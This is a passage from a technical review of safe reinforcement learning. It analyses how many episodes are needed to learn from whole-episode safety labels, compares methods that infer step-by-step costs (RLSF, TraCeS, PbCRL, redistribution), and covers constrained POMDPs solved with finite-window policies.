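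All three papers extend their results to pairwise comparisons of episodes, as in RLHF. The powers of H stay the same, but the constants grow exponentially with the range of possible totals. If one episode is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so their choice no longer shows how much better it is. In Ren and Xie's bound, where totals can reach H, the number of episodes needed increases by a factor on the order of e^(γH), where γ measures how consistently people pick the better episode. When episodes are long and people choose consistently, that factor is larger than every power of H in the table.

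### When the label requires every step to succeed

Ren and Xie also study the all-success label, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Like most safety verdicts, this label is not a sum over steps. They prove that learning from it can require on the order of 2^H episodes, even with deterministic transitions and C_sa equal to 2.

The paper's example works like a combination lock. Each of the H steps has one state and two actions, only one of which is right. The behaviour policy chooses at random, and the label is 1 only if all H choices are right, so only one of the 2^H possible action sequences earns it. An episode with label 0 rules out a single sequence and leaves the remaining ones equally plausible.

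To make this precise, the proof compares two locks with different combinations. Their data are identical unless some episode happens to hit one of the two combinations, which has a probability of at most n · 2^(1−H) in n episodes. Without such an episode, no learner can tell the locks apart, so it must do badly on at least one of them. The worst-case expected shortfall is therefore at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

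when the best policy has a value of 1. At H = 20, a learner with 262,144 episodes or fewer has a shortfall of at least ⅛. The behaviour policy needs about a million episodes, on average, to produce its first success.

The lock is hard only because of the label:

| Feedback on each episode | Episodes needed for a 20-step lock |
|---|---|
| Whether each step was right | 1 |
| How many steps were right | About 20 |
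| Whether every step was right | About a million |

With feedback on every step, one episode is enough, because a wrong action reveals that the other one is right. If the feedback is only the number of right steps, about 20 sufficiently different episodes are enough, because each total gives an equation that helps solve for the combination. The theorem covers recorded data, but an agent that chose its own actions would do little better. It could avoid repeating a failed sequence, but would still need about half a million attempts on average.

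"Stayed safe throughout" is an all-success label. If each step earns 1 when it is safe and 0 when it is not, the product over an episode is 1 exactly when the episode contains no violation. The average of this product across episodes is one minus the violation rate. A learner that tries to minimise the violation rate using only "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts therefore faces the problem in the theorem. Good coverage of individual states and actions does not guarantee that it can succeed with a realistic amount of data.

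### Rare violations and early stops

The lock is an extreme case for safety, since random behaviour violates the requirement in all but one in a million episodes. Real systems usually collect data with a policy that is already fairly safe. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses the wrong action with probability q at each of the 20 steps:

| Wrong choices (q) | Episodes with a "safe" verdict | Average wait for the first one |
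|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 episodes |
| 20% | 1.2% | 87 episodes |
| 5% | 36% | 2.8 episodes |
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 episodes |

One "safe" verdict reveals the whole combination, so the learner doesn't need exponentially many episodes when violations are rare. The same reasoning applies beyond the lock if each state-action pair is either always safe or always unsafe. A "safe" verdict then shows that every pair in the trace is safe, and the learner can restrict itself to pairs shown to be safe. This works quickly only if the pairs that a good policy needs occur more often in the data than violations do.

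Often an action raises the chance of a violation without guaranteeing one, as when the robot goes fast on a wet floor. A single "safe" verdict then doesn't show that any action in the episode was free of risk. But when the risks are small and independent, the chance of at least one violation is close to their sum. If the risks at the individual steps sum to 5%, for example, that chance is between 4.87% and 5%. The verdict is therefore almost a noisy label for the episode's total cost, and the results for sums apply approximately. The main difficulty is waiting for unsafe episodes to learn from, which occur on average once per thousand episodes at a violation rate of 0.1%.

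Rare violations do not help if the label also depends on success at a long task. Suppose a wrong choice is harmless but makes the delivery fail, and the judge reports only whether the robot "delivered safely". The data then contain no violations, but the label is the same as in the lock, so learning to deliver still takes about a million episodes. Every policy in this example is safe, so only learning the task requires exponentially many episodes.

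Stopping the episode at the first violation also changes the problem if the learner can see where it stopped. In the lock, a stop at step 7 shows that the first six actions were right and the seventh was wrong. An agent that chooses its own actions can repeat the ones it knows are right and continue from there, so it learns the combination in at most 20 episodes. Nearly all of those episodes end in a violation, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

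Early stops help much less with recorded data. A random behaviour policy reaches step 20 in only one of about 500,000 episodes, so the dataset contains almost nothing about the last steps. The number of episodes needed to cover those steps still grows exponentially with episode length. Early stops help little or not at all if the trace does not show where the episode stopped, or if the learner cannot distinguish a violation from an ordinary ending such as a timeout.

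### Two coefficients for tractable labels

Ren and Xie identify a class of labels for which the number of episodes needed to learn grows only polynomially. The learner must know the rule that combines the step rewards, and the rule must work backwards from the last step, with each step scaling or shifting the result of the steps after it. Sums and all-success labels both have this form. The bound on the number of episodes depends on two coefficients.

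The reward process coefficient, κ, measures how much information is lost when the label combines the steps. For each pair of candidate reward functions, the average squared difference between their step rewards, summed over the steps, is divided by the average squared difference between their labels. κ is the largest such ratio. For the lock, the largest ratio comes from two combinations that differ at every step. Their step rewards always differ, but their labels differ only when an episode matches one of them, so κ = H · 2^(H−1), or about ten million at H = 20. If the label were the number of correct steps instead, κ would be 1.

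The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ, measures how much information is lost during planning. Planning algorithms calculate the value of an action from the reward for that step and the value of what follows. When the label is a sum of step rewards, a change in the step reward changes the result by the same amount, so χ is 1. When the label records whether every step succeeded, the algorithm multiplies the step reward by v, the probability that all later steps succeed. If v is 0.01, two estimates that disagree completely about whether the current step is safe give results that differ by only 0.01. If every candidate value function keeps v at ½ or more, χ is at most 4.

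For labels between 0 and 1, learning requires on the order of κ · H² · C_sa/ε² + χ · H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning is feasible when the coefficients are small, and it can be feasible even when they are large. One reason is that κ depends on the worst pair of candidates, even if the data would quickly rule that pair out. In the lock with q = 5%, κ is extremely large, although the learner needs only about three episodes. κ also measures how well the labels identify the step rewards, which a learner may not need to know exactly. In the two-corridor example, moving 0.1 between the corridors changes no total. κ is therefore infinite if the candidates include both versions, but the best policy is still easy to find. Ren and Xie acknowledge that they do not fully characterise which labels are learnable.

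### These theorems let the learner see the states

All of these theorems assume that the learner sees the state at every step of every trace and lacks only the step rewards. None of the four papers covers a learner that sees only observations and receives only one label per episode.

The negative results still apply when the state is hidden, because an environment with visible states is a special case in which each observation reveals the state. The positive results do not necessarily carry over. A learner could treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state, but each history at the last step then belongs to only one complete trace, so C_sa becomes the ratio for complete traces. Jia and colleagues note the same effect in language models, where the state is all the text so far. When a coin toss picks between two actions at each of 20 steps, the coefficient rises from 2 to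 about a million. Using only a window of recent observations, which a later section covers, limits this growth but introduces an approximation error.

Giving the learner the true states during training does not fully solve the problem either, because an agent that cannot see the state usually acts from memory. Suppose the robot picks a speed based on its first sensor reading and keeps it in both corridors. The data then contain only fast-fast trips (total 1.1) and slow-slow trips (total 0.9). If each kind makes up half of the data, both speeds are well covered in both corridors and C_sa is only 2. But the learner cannot tell from the totals which corridor makes the difference, so no amount of such data would show it that the best trip is fast in the first corridor and slow in the second. The proof by Jia and colleagues excludes this case by requiring a memoryless behaviour policy. Pooling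 the records of two memoryless policies, one always fast and one always slow, would cause the same problem.

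## Inferring step-by-step safety costs from episode labels

Constrained reinforcement learning algorithms need a cost for every step, and a judge who labels whole episodes does not supply one. Several research groups fill the gap with the same recipe:

1. Collect episodes and have a judge label them "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Train a model that scores each step, so that the scores together predict the episode's label.
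3. Turn the scores into costs and run an ordinary constrained algorithm on them.

The last step usually uses PPO-Lagrangian, which maximises reward minus λ times cost. It raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In most versions of the recipe, the improved policy then produces new episodes for the judge, and the cycle repeats.

### Several cost assignments fit the same labels

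Let p(s, a) be the model's probability that action a is safe in state s. If an episode is safe only when every step is, the predicted probability of a "safe" label is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₁, a₁) · p(s₂, a₂) · … · p(s_H, a_H)

With y = 1 for "safe" and y = 0 for "unsafe", the log-likelihood of the labels is

Σ over episodes of [y · log p(τ) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(τ))]

Suppose the robot crosses three corridors, and the data contain equal numbers of three traces:

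| Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Corridor 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Slow | Safe |
| Slow | Fast | Slow | Safe |
| Fast | Slow | Fast | Unsafe |

One model assigns a cost to speed in corridor 1 and zero to every other step. Another assigns a cost only to speed in corridor 3. Both predict every label with probability 1, so their likelihoods are equal and would stay equal with more copies of the same traces.

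The choice matters once the robot optimises for speed. The best policy is slow, fast, fast if the model treats corridor 1 as dangerous, and fast, fast, slow if it treats corridor 3 as dangerous. If corridor 3 is actually the dangerous one, a robot trained on the first model violates the requirement in every episode. A single labelled trace of fast, slow, slow would have shown which corridor is dangerous.

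An unknown cost limit adds another ambiguity, because adding the same constant to an episode's total cost and to the limit leaves the predicted label unchanged (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026, *TraCeS*).

### Blaming every step of an unsafe episode

The likelihood is also hard to maximise when episodes are long. If each of 500 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the product is only 0.7%. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, found that the training gradients quickly vanished or exploded. Their method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), gives every step the label of its episode and minimises the ordinary classification loss:

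−Σ over steps of [y · log p(s, a) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(s, a))]

The best p(s, a) is then the share of the pair's occurrences that fall in safe episodes. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if this share is below one half and 0 otherwise.

In the three-corridor data, the robot goes fast in corridors 1 and 3 only in unsafe episodes, so going fast in either one gets a cost of 1. The robot therefore learns to go slowly in corridors 1 and 3 and fast in corridor 2, which is safe whichever corridor is dangerous but slower than necessary. Going slowly in corridor 2 occurs equally often under both labels and narrowly avoids a cost of 1. If the unsafe trace were twice as common, this harmless action would get a cost of 1 too.

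Chirra and colleagues prove that such errors can only overestimate the cost. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe episode, so it always gets a cost of 1. Any policy that meets the limit under the inferred costs therefore also meets it under the true costs. The proof assumes correct labels, feedback on every state-action pair and an exact minimum of the loss. Training a neural network on a few thousand episodes meets the last two assumptions at best approximately, so the proof does not guarantee that the trained policy meets the limit.

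In the experiments, the judge was a script with access to the true costs. In seven tasks from standard robotics simulators, each label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the script labelled about 650 to 4,200 episodes per task. In the obstacle and driving tasks, it labelled every step. One of these tasks, Point Goal, used nearly eight million labels, from 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps.

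With whole-episode labels, RLSF earned a reward of 2,783 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, against 2,947 for the best PPO-Lagrangian run given the true costs. On Point Circle, where the robot must stay between two boundaries, it earned 36.4 against 45.3. The share of unsafe steps was 0.05% on Walker2d and 1.9% on Point Circle. In a 500-step Point Circle episode, 1.9% is more than nine unsafe steps, where the limit was zero.

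The overestimation can be large. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ran RLSF with longer-horizon feedback on a Goal task with a cost limit of 20. The inferred cost averaged 89.5 per episode, while the true cost averaged 8.2. The agent avoided so much that it earned a reward of only 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent given the true costs.

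### Credits that multiply to a probability

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, replaces yes-or-no costs with graded ones and does not require a known cost limit. It assumes only that once an episode becomes unsafe, it stays unsafe. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the episode so far, gives each step a credit between 0 and 1. The product of the credits so far is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred yet. A credit of 1 leaves that probability unchanged, and a credit of 0.1 cuts it by 90%. Training maximises the likelihood directly, using sums of logarithms and a floor on each log-credit for numerical stability.

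The policy's share of acceptable episodes should be at least d, which is 0.9 in the main experiments. Constrained algorithms need a cost that adds up over steps, so TraCeS uses −log(credit) as the cost of a step and −log d, about 0.105, as the limit. This is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose the model gives 95% of episodes a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 0.95, which satisfies the 90% requirement, but the average cost per episode is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

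The extra strictness gives no protection if the model's predictions are wrong. Low and colleagues describe the credits as surrogates used to control the policy, not as recovered costs. They bound the gap between the two forms of the constraint, but the bound doesn't account for errors in the predictions.

The main experiments also use more than one verdict per episode. A script labels the trace so far every 20 steps, or every 5 in shorter tasks, so a 1,000-step episode gets 50 verdicts but still counts as one labelled episode. If the trace is safe at step 20 and unsafe at step 40, the first violation happened between those steps. The average cost was below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks after roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes, not counting those used for pretraining. However, the policy was trained to keep the cost below 25 in 90% of episodes, and the average does not show whether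 it did.

Low and colleagues tested four tasks with a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes. The comparison with the main experiments is approximate because the numbers of labelled episodes differ.

| Task (cost limit 25) | Reward, regular checkpoints | Cost, regular checkpoints | Reward, end label only | Cost, end label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,885 | 19.5 | 2,519 | 16.6 |
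| HalfCheetah | 2,373 | 22.4 | 1,530 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 591 | 21.4 | 518 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 568 | 23.3 | 511 | 6.2 |

Reward fell in every task, and two of the four average costs exceeded the limit. The HalfCheetah cost varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 51.6.

Graded credits did not always beat RLSF either. On Walker2d, Low and colleagues measured a reward of 2,798 and a cost of 0.3 for RLSF, against 2,211 and 24.1 for TraCeS. But RLSF was given the cost limit and used almost three times as many labelled episodes. On CarCircle1, RLSF exceeded the limit with an average cost of 33.8, while TraCeS earned more reward at a cost of 11.3.

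### Adding comparisons between episodes

A verdict of "unsafe" does not show how bad an episode was, yet a limit on expected cost depends on exactly that. Li and colleagues therefore ask the judge to compare pairs of episodes as well as label each one. Their method, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), learns a cost for each step. With Ĉ(τ) as the discounted total for an episode and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as before, the model is

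- P(the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁))
- P(the judge labels τ "safe") = σ(−Ĉ(τ))

The scale is arbitrary, so the learned limit is zero.

Comparisons determine the order of the episodes' total costs but not their average. Suppose the true limit is 20, three episodes cost 15 each and a fourth costs 95. The average is 35, which is above the limit. A model that scores the episodes −1, −1, −1 and 1 gets every label and comparison right, but its average is −0.5, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint. Li and colleagues argue that safety costs often have long tails like this because one accident tends to lead to others.

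The remedy, a "dead zone", replaces −log σ(Ĉ(τ)) with −log σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ) in the loss for unsafe episodes, which pushes their totals further above zero. If the fourth score rises to 5, the average becomes 0.5 and the model detects the violation. Another loss term rewards variation in cost between episodes to give the policy a clearer signal.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of unsafe episodes, but not that the increase is the right size. They also prove, under standard assumptions about learning rates and stability, that the algorithm converges to a locally best policy for the *learned* constraint. They rely on experiments to test whether that policy satisfies the true constraint.

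Each method could use 20,000 simulated queries. PbCRL used 18,000 on recorded episodes and 2,000 during policy training. The recordings came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, the baseline with access to the true costs. Users without those costs would need another source of recordings. The table gives reward and then true cost per episode on the three navigation tasks.

| Task and cost limit | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard comparison model | RLSF |
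|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL also kept the average cost below the limit in three locomotion tasks. On Button, the standard comparison model predicted 82% of labels correctly and PbCRL 80%, but only PbCRL produced a policy within the limit. High accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that a cost model is safe to optimise against.

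### Episodes that stop at the first violation

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) train a sequence model on a fixed set of recordings, using squared error as the loss. The model reads the trace so far and predicts whether the episode will be labelled unsafe. Each step's cost is the change in the prediction, and a correction at the last step makes the costs sum to the label. If the predictions in a three-step unsafe episode are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and the correction adds 0.3 to the last step to bring the total to 1.

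An automated judge cuts each recorded unsafe episode at its first violation, so the learner knows that the last step was unsafe and the earlier ones were not. The learner therefore already has the true costs of the recorded steps. The model adds early warning by moving part of the cost to the steps that led up to the violation. Its results do not apply when a judge watches a full episode and only then reports that something went wrong.

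Gelo and colleagues prove that if the redistributed costs sum to the label in every episode, every policy keeps the same expected cost, and the best policy under the cost limit does not change. This holds however poor the sequence model is, so it is not evidence that the individual step costs are right. The result also applies to undiscounted costs, whereas their training algorithm discounts them. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 100 is weighted by 0.37, which rises to 0.61 if the cost is moved to step 50.

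The experiments cover highway driving and a robot arm that must avoid a spherical region, with 5,000 recorded episodes each. Gelo and colleagues report roughly a fifth as many violations and no statistically significant loss of reward (p = 0.35 on the driving task), but a test on a handful of training runs could easily miss a real loss. They tried five cost limits per method, trained three policies at each and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so a typical run may do worse.

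### Violations during training and thin data

That offline method causes no violations during training because it learns from recordings, although these came largely from policies that ignored safety. RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL learn by acting and don't limit violations during training. Low and colleagues acknowledge that exploration can be unsafe until the cost model and the policy stabilize.

All four methods are weak where labels are scarce, because the policy acts on costs that the model has to guess. Overestimating costs is the cautious response, but such errors tend to persist. Chirra and colleagues explain that the policy avoids regions where the model overestimates the cost, so no new labels correct the error, whereas it visits regions where the cost is underestimated and gets labels that correct the estimate. When they kept only the feedback from about the last two rounds, the policies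 became overly conservative. Raising the cost limit to compensate improved performance on one task, but their safety result no longer applies if the increase exceeds the bias, and nobody knows the size of the bias in advance.

The other main remedy is to choose which episodes to have labelled. RLSF requests labels only for episodes with enough states unlike any the judge has seen. With about 2,000 labelled episodes, this worked better than choosing episodes at random or by the model's uncertainty. TraCeS picks episodes whose predicted cost is most uncertain relative to its average. With 1,000 labelled episodes and a cost limit of 25, this reduced the average cost from 31.1 under random selection to 18.0 on Hopper, and from 30.8 to 24.3 on BallRun. In the other ten tasks, random selection also met the limit.

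PbCRL met the limit only with the 2,000 queries on the agent's own episodes, which lowered its average cost from 22.7 to 18.5 on Goal and from 37.5 to 34.9 on Push.

More labels help less if some are wrong. When Low and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the average cost on Hopper rose from 18.0 to 33.9. At 20% it was 49.0, although costs on the other three tasks stayed close to the limit or below it. In a small study they also ran, a human judge labelled 100 episodes per run by whether a simulated robot fell. After training with TraCeS, 67% of episodes had no falls, compared with 50% for RLSF.

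### When the model cannot see what made a step unsafe

All four papers define their problem with a fully visible state. Some of their simulated robots receive speed and distance readings, but the papers' analyses do not treat the rest of the state as hidden. This matters most for RLSF, whose safety result relies on each state-action pair being either always safe or always unsafe.

For the robot with the wet-floor sensor, going fast is safe in 98.8% of cases after a "dry" reading and in 76.5% after a "wet" one. Both shares are above one half, so RLSF would assign speed a cost of zero after either reading. The robot would always go fast and fall in 5% of episodes, while its inferred cost stayed at zero. The inferred cost is too low here because going fast, though unsafe on a wet floor, also appears in many safe episodes.

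Graded credits can handle this case if the model fits the frequencies well. The cost of going fast would be −log 0.988, or 0.012, after "dry" and −log 0.765, or 0.27, after "wet". For a 2% limit on the violation rate, TraCeS would set the cost limit at −log 0.98, or 0.020. The average cost per episode is 0.056 for always going fast, which exceeds the limit, and 0.010 for going fast only after "dry", which is within it.

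The robot has only one reading in this example. In longer episodes, the policy would need memory. TraCeS partly provides this by also giving the policy the recurrent network's summary of the trace.

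## Learning under a cost limit with memory in place of state

When the agent cannot see the state, its latest observation often lacks information it needs. Suppose the delivery robot takes two independent readings of the floor before it chooses a speed. Its belief that the floor is wet is about 16% after "wet, dry" and about 0.5% after "dry, dry". A policy that used only the latest reading would treat the two cases alike, because that reading is "dry" in both.

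In principle, the policy can treat the entire history as its state, which turns a constrained POMDP into an ordinary constrained MDP. Zaccaria and colleagues note that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the cost limit. But with two actions and two observations, there are about 550 billion possible histories of 20 observations and the 19 actions between them, and each further step multiplies that number by four.

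Hogewind and colleagues mention that a deterministic policy can be suboptimal in a constrained POMDP, so the best policy may also have to randomise. For example, suppose the robot with one reading has a limit of 0.03 falls per episode. Going fast only after "dry" causes 0.01 falls per episode, and always going fast causes 0.05. If the robot also tosses a coin after each "wet" reading and goes fast on heads, it reaches the limit exactly and goes fast in 91.5% of episodes, compared with 83% for the best policy without a coin.

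### Hard to plan, and separately hard to learn

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an unlimited horizon, whether some policy beats a given value. The result covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards, and the problem of avoiding bad states. For undiscounted objectives, even approximating the answer is undecidable.

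Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards add little to the total. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1, so a planner can stop there. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning over a finite number of steps is still PSPACE-complete when states are partially observed, which makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, whereas planning with visible states takes polynomial time.

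Limiting the policy's memory sometimes makes an undecidable problem decidable. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, study a requirement on the long-run average reward that must hold with probability one. Whether any policy meets it is undecidable, but whether a policy with finite memory meets it can be decided in exponential time.

Learning has a difficulty of its own, which unlimited computing power would not remove. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) demonstrates it with a combination lock. This lock differs from the one in "What it costs to learn from one label per episode", where the learner saw the states but not the step rewards. Here the agent gets a reward after every step, and the state is hidden:

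- The hidden state starts as "good" and turns "bad" for the rest of the episode at the first wrong action.
- Until the last step, the agent always sees the same dummy observation and receives a reward of 0.
- At the last step, it sees which state it is in, and earns 1 if the state is good.

With A actions and H steps, the agent must search through A^(H−1) sequences, which is 524,288 for two actions and 20 steps. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the task to a slot machine with that many arms, and credits the underlying lower bounds to Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) and Jin and colleagues (2020). More informative observations make learning easier, but *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that some of the difficulty remains even when the observations carry information about the state.

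The cost limit adds little to this difficulty. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) analysed constrained learning with visible states and found that the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits. In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for 100 limits is about 23% higher than for one. However, the bound has an extra factor for the number of states, and the learned policy may exceed each limit by a small ε.

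### A window of recent steps

Zaccaria and colleagues make the problem finite by keeping only the last l actions and the l + 1 observations around them, and treating each such window as a state. For each window, they compute a belief as if the episode had begun where the window begins, then average the true costs, the rewards and the probabilities of the next observation over that belief. The result is a constrained MDP with finitely many states, which standard methods can solve.

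The window's belief can differ from the belief based on the full history, because it ignores everything earlier. The method works if old information loses its influence, a property known as filter stability. The paper measures disagreement between two beliefs by their total variation distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no possible state. It assumes that for some κ between 0 and 1, whenever two histories receive the same next action and observation,

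distance after the update ≤ (1 − κ) · distance before it

After l steps, the window's belief is then within (1 − κ)^l of the full belief.

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives conditions under which old information fades at a known rate. Every state must be reachable from every other in one step with probability at least α, and every observation must have probability at least β in every state. With S states, the rate is ρ = Sαβ. Suppose the robot's floor switches between wet and dry with probability 0.3 per step, and the robot's least likely sensor reading has probability 0.1. Then ρ = 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06.

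By this formula, a noisier sensor would allow a shorter window, because one clear reading can magnify a small disagreement. If the floor never changes and two observers put the chance of "wet" at 1% and 2%, a single "wet" reading raises their estimates to 7.5% and 14%. The gap grows more than sixfold, so no κ satisfies the assumption, even though many readings would eventually lead both observers to the right answer.

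Zaccaria and colleagues state that their results also hold under a weaker condition, in which the disagreement shrinks over several steps instead of at each one. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) uses another weaker condition, which requires the disagreement to shrink only on average over observations. The paper applies this condition to a four-state example in which some transitions are impossible. Jordan and Kamgarpour's condition excludes that example.

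### A clue at the start, needed at the end

No such relaxation helps when an early observation stays relevant forever. Suppose a sign at the depot shows whether the left or right loading bay is flooded, and the robot must then drive down a long, featureless corridor and pick a bay. Two histories can differ only in what the sign showed. The resulting beliefs share no possible state at the start or end of the corridor, so their distance stays at 1 and κ would have to be 0.

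Once the corridor is longer than the window, the robot no longer has the sign in memory when it chooses a bay, so it can only guess. If the two bays are equally likely to be flooded, it enters the flooded one half the time. A longer window helps only in corridors short enough to fit within it. A single bit of memory, set at the depot and kept until the end, would be enough for any corridor. Tracking the set of states that are still possible, as the shields in the next section do, would also preserve the clue.

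### How long the window has to be

With costs between 0 and 1, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that for any window policy, the true total cost and the cost computed from the window model differ by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

The same bound applies to rewards. At each step, the window model's immediate cost is off by at most 2(1 − κ)^l, and so are its probabilities for the next observation. The error in the probabilities matters more because the future total can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Together, the two errors come to at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) per step, and summing over a discounted run multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ).

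For γ = 0.9, the formula becomes 200(1 − κ)^l. The largest possible total cost is 10, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the range. The table counts full windows with two actions and two observations.

| κ | Steps needed for an error of at most 0.1 | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8.4 million |
| 0.3 | 22 | 35 trillion |
| 0.1 | 73 | about 2 × 10⁴⁴ |

The bound gives no usable guarantee for short windows. At κ = 0.1, it exceeds the largest possible cost when the window is shorter than 29 steps.

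The error also affects safety, because a policy that meets the limit d in the window model may exceed it in the real environment. Training against the tighter limit d − δ(l) prevents this, because every window policy that meets the tighter limit in the model meets d in the real environment.

Tightening is possible only if some policy stays below d by a margin of more than 2δ(l), and the reward guarantee weakens when that margin is small. With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.475, an 11-step window keeps the cost error below 0.1, but the bound on the difference in optimal reward is about 7 out of a possible 10. Bringing that bound below 0.1 requires a 17-step window, which has 34 billion possible forms.

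### The algorithm and what its theorem bounds

The algorithm starts with a policy that chooses actions at random and a penalty λ of zero. It then repeats three operations:

1. Estimate the policy's total cost, and for each window and action the total of reward minus λ times cost that follows.
2. Make actions with higher estimates more likely, using the same exponential update as OPAC's actor.
3. Adjust λ as in PPO-Lagrangian, keeping it between zero and a fixed maximum.

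Earlier work on constrained POMDPs mostly assumed a known model. Zaccaria and colleagues describe their theorem as the first to bound both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation after finitely many iterations when the agent must learn by acting. The bound on the violation consists of the window error left after tightening, the estimation error from operation 1, and an optimisation error that shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations.

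The constants are large. With γ = 0.9, four actions, a limit of 0.692 and a margin of 0.475, the optimisation error alone is about 3.6, five times the limit, after 10,000 iterations. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 13 million iterations.

Jordan and Kamgarpour show that for a fixed window, the amount of data needed to learn the window model grows only as 1/ε², the same rate as when the state is visible. But each extra step in the window multiplies their bound by (A/β)², which is 400 for two actions and the robot's sensor. Their learner also collects its data by acting at random, which is unsafe in many environments.

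Zaccaria and colleagues analyse a different estimator, which needs about 1/ε⁴ interactions to bring the error within ε of a floor. The window and the estimator set this floor, and more data does not lower it. The interaction count depends on every policy along the way continuing to explore, which the algorithm does not ensure.

The theorem bounds the average cost of all K policies, not the cost of the last one, so low-cost policies can offset high-cost ones. If half of them cost 0.2 and half cost 1.184, the average is 0.692 and the measured violation is zero. To achieve the average in practice, an operator would pick one of the K policies at random for each episode.

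A limit on expected discounted cost also does not rule out unsafe episodes. With γ = 0.9, one unsafe visit after four steps adds 0.9⁴, or 0.656, to the discounted cost. A policy that enters an unsafe cell once in every episode, at that point or later, therefore stays within a limit of 0.692 even though its violation rate is 100%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) instead bounds the violation rate. This is stricter than bounding the risk at each step, since a 1% risk at each of 20 steps can make up to 20% of episodes unsafe.

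The algorithm also relies on step-by-step costs. A total per episode would be enough to adjust λ, but updating the policy requires knowing which windows and actions led to the cost. The earlier results on learning from totals do not solve this problem, because they assume that the learner observes the states.

### The gridworld results

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal on the far side and some unsafe cells. Instead of its position, the agent sees one of five signals ("safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal"). The signal is random 10% of the time and the move 30%. The limit on expected discounted cost is 0.692. The table shows averages over the policies from 10,000 iterations, with exact estimates in operation 1.

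| Window length l | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer windows improved both measures, but at l = 4 the cost was still 34% over the limit. A planner that was given the model and tracked the full belief achieved a reward of 3.426 within the limit. With the position visible, the best constrained policy achieves 4.162, so hiding it lowers the reward by about 18% even for a nearly ideal planner.

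The researchers did not tighten the limit to d − δ(l) in their experiments because κ was unknown. When they lowered the limit by hand at l = 3, both cost and reward fell. The main runs also used policy updates several hundred to several thousand times larger than the theorem prescribes. With the prescribed step sizes, violations fell further, but reward improved much more slowly.

No κ fits this gridworld. At the start, the agent knows its cell exactly. After a long run of "goal" signals, its belief is almost entirely on the goal, which it cannot leave. If the same action and signal then follow both histories, the first belief still covers only the start and its neighbours, and the second is still almost entirely on the goal. The distance between the two beliefs stays close to 1. The experiment is therefore evidence that windows can help where the assumption fails, not a test of the theorem.

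### States that the learner sees after each episode

Privileged information can include the true states. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) formalises the case where the agent acts on observations alone and the learner receives the full sequence of hidden states after each episode. The learner can then estimate the transition and observation probabilities by counting, much as in an ordinary MDP. The total shortfall of the paper's algorithm, HOP-B, grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of observations and the horizon.

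In the combination lock, the learner can identify the first wrong action from the recorded states, as it could from an early stop in the previous lock. With two actions and 20 steps, it again needs at most 20 episodes, instead of searching 524,288 sequences.

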